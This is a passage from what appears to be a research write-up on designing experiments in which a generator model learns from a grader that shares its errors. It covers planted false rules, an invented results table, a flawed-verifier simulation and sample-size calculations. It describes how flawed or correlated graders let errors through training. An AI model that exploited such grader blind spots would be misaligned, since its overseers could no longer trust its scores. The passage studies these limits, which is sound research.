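Further versions could mix in half of the other type's text to test whether the harm grows with the overlap. A copy of each generator could also serve as its grader, so that the two share weights as well as data. Yue and Vance's hand-set verdicts and matched random rejections could then confirm that the verdicts on the false rules cause the difference.

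Small models should be enough for a first attempt. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning already works on models early in pretraining, and that having the right pretraining data matters more than model size. Wang's runs took about 67 hours in total on one GPU. Arithmetic allows even smaller experiments. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) added wrong answers to the data that small networks generated to train themselves on addition. The networks tolerated these errors up to a threshold, but repeated exposure reinforced the errors.

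### Dividing up an invented result

Suppose the experiment also includes an answer key and a final run that trains on correct solutions. The results below are invented.

| Training | Final accuracy | Gain over the row above | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related grader | 0.63 | | |
| Unrelated grader of equal accuracy | 0.70 | 0.07 | Errors shared with the generator |
| Gold reward | 0.75 | 0.05 | The grader's other errors |
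| Correct solutions | 0.85 | 0.10 | The limit of learning from rewards under this recipe |

The grader would account for 0.12 of the 0.22 gap between the lowest and highest results, and more than half of that 0.12 would come from shared errors. The generator's limit under the recipe would account for the other 0.10. The remaining 0.15 up to a perfect score would still be unexplained, but it could reflect the model's size, too little training or ambiguous questions.

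This division assumes that every run started from the same generator, used the same questions and had levelled off before the final measurement. It also assumes that the related and unrelated graders differ only in which errors they share with the generator. If the unrelated grader also gave clearer partial credit, that would account for part of the 0.07.

The solutions must not reveal facts needed to answer the test questions, or the last gain would measure new information instead of the limit of the recipe. The attribution also depends on the order of the changes. If a generator that had first learned from solutions fell from 0.85 to 0.70 under the related grader, the grader's errors would lower the score by 0.15 instead of 0.12. The figures therefore may not hold for another recipe.

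Rajput and colleagues used a simulation to separate the two limits in a similar way. They trained a small classifier on corrections to the answers a verifier rejected, but the verifier accepted every answer in one fixed region. The classifier's error rate fell from 0.438 to 0.304 over eight rounds. When the verifier was perfect and the classifier still trained only on rejected answers, the error rate fell to 0.283, so the verifier's errors accounted for 0.021 of the final error rate. Training on every item, including those the classifier already got right, lowered the error rate to 0.248. Most of the remaining error therefore came from the learner and its training data.

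The verifier mattered far more for the answers that reached the user. The simulation replaced each rejected answer with the true one, so the perfect verifier let no errors through. With the flawed verifier, 24.9 per cent of the delivered answers were wrong. An experiment on ceilings should therefore test the generator without a grader filtering its answers.

### How many questions and how many runs?

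Small differences like these need large tests. For two models with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of questions per model that gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a five-point difference at an accuracy near 0.7 takes about 1,300 questions per model. In the invented result, detecting the 0.07 from shared errors would take about 710 questions, and detecting the 0.05 from the grader's other errors would take about 1,250. With 200 questions per model and an accuracy near 0.6, the smallest difference with an 80 per cent chance of detection is about 14 points.

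Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number of questions needed, because those that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. If 20 per cent of the questions are ones that only one model gets right, about 630 shared questions are enough to detect a five-point difference in accuracy.

The required number of questions rises again if several of them test the same planted rule. A model that has learned the false rule will probably get most of those questions wrong, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated questions. If each rule has m questions and their results have correlation r, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten questions per rule and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and 1,300 questions become about 3,600, so adding new rules is more useful than adding questions about existing ones.

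More questions can't make up for too few training runs. In Wang's control, the two runs of the smaller generator with the answer key differed only in their random seed, but accuracy changed by −0.008 in one and +0.052 in the other. Some of that difference comes from the limited number of test questions. If final accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of three points, detecting a five-point difference takes about six runs per arm, even with unlimited questions. It takes about seven if the experimenter has to estimate the variation from the same runs.
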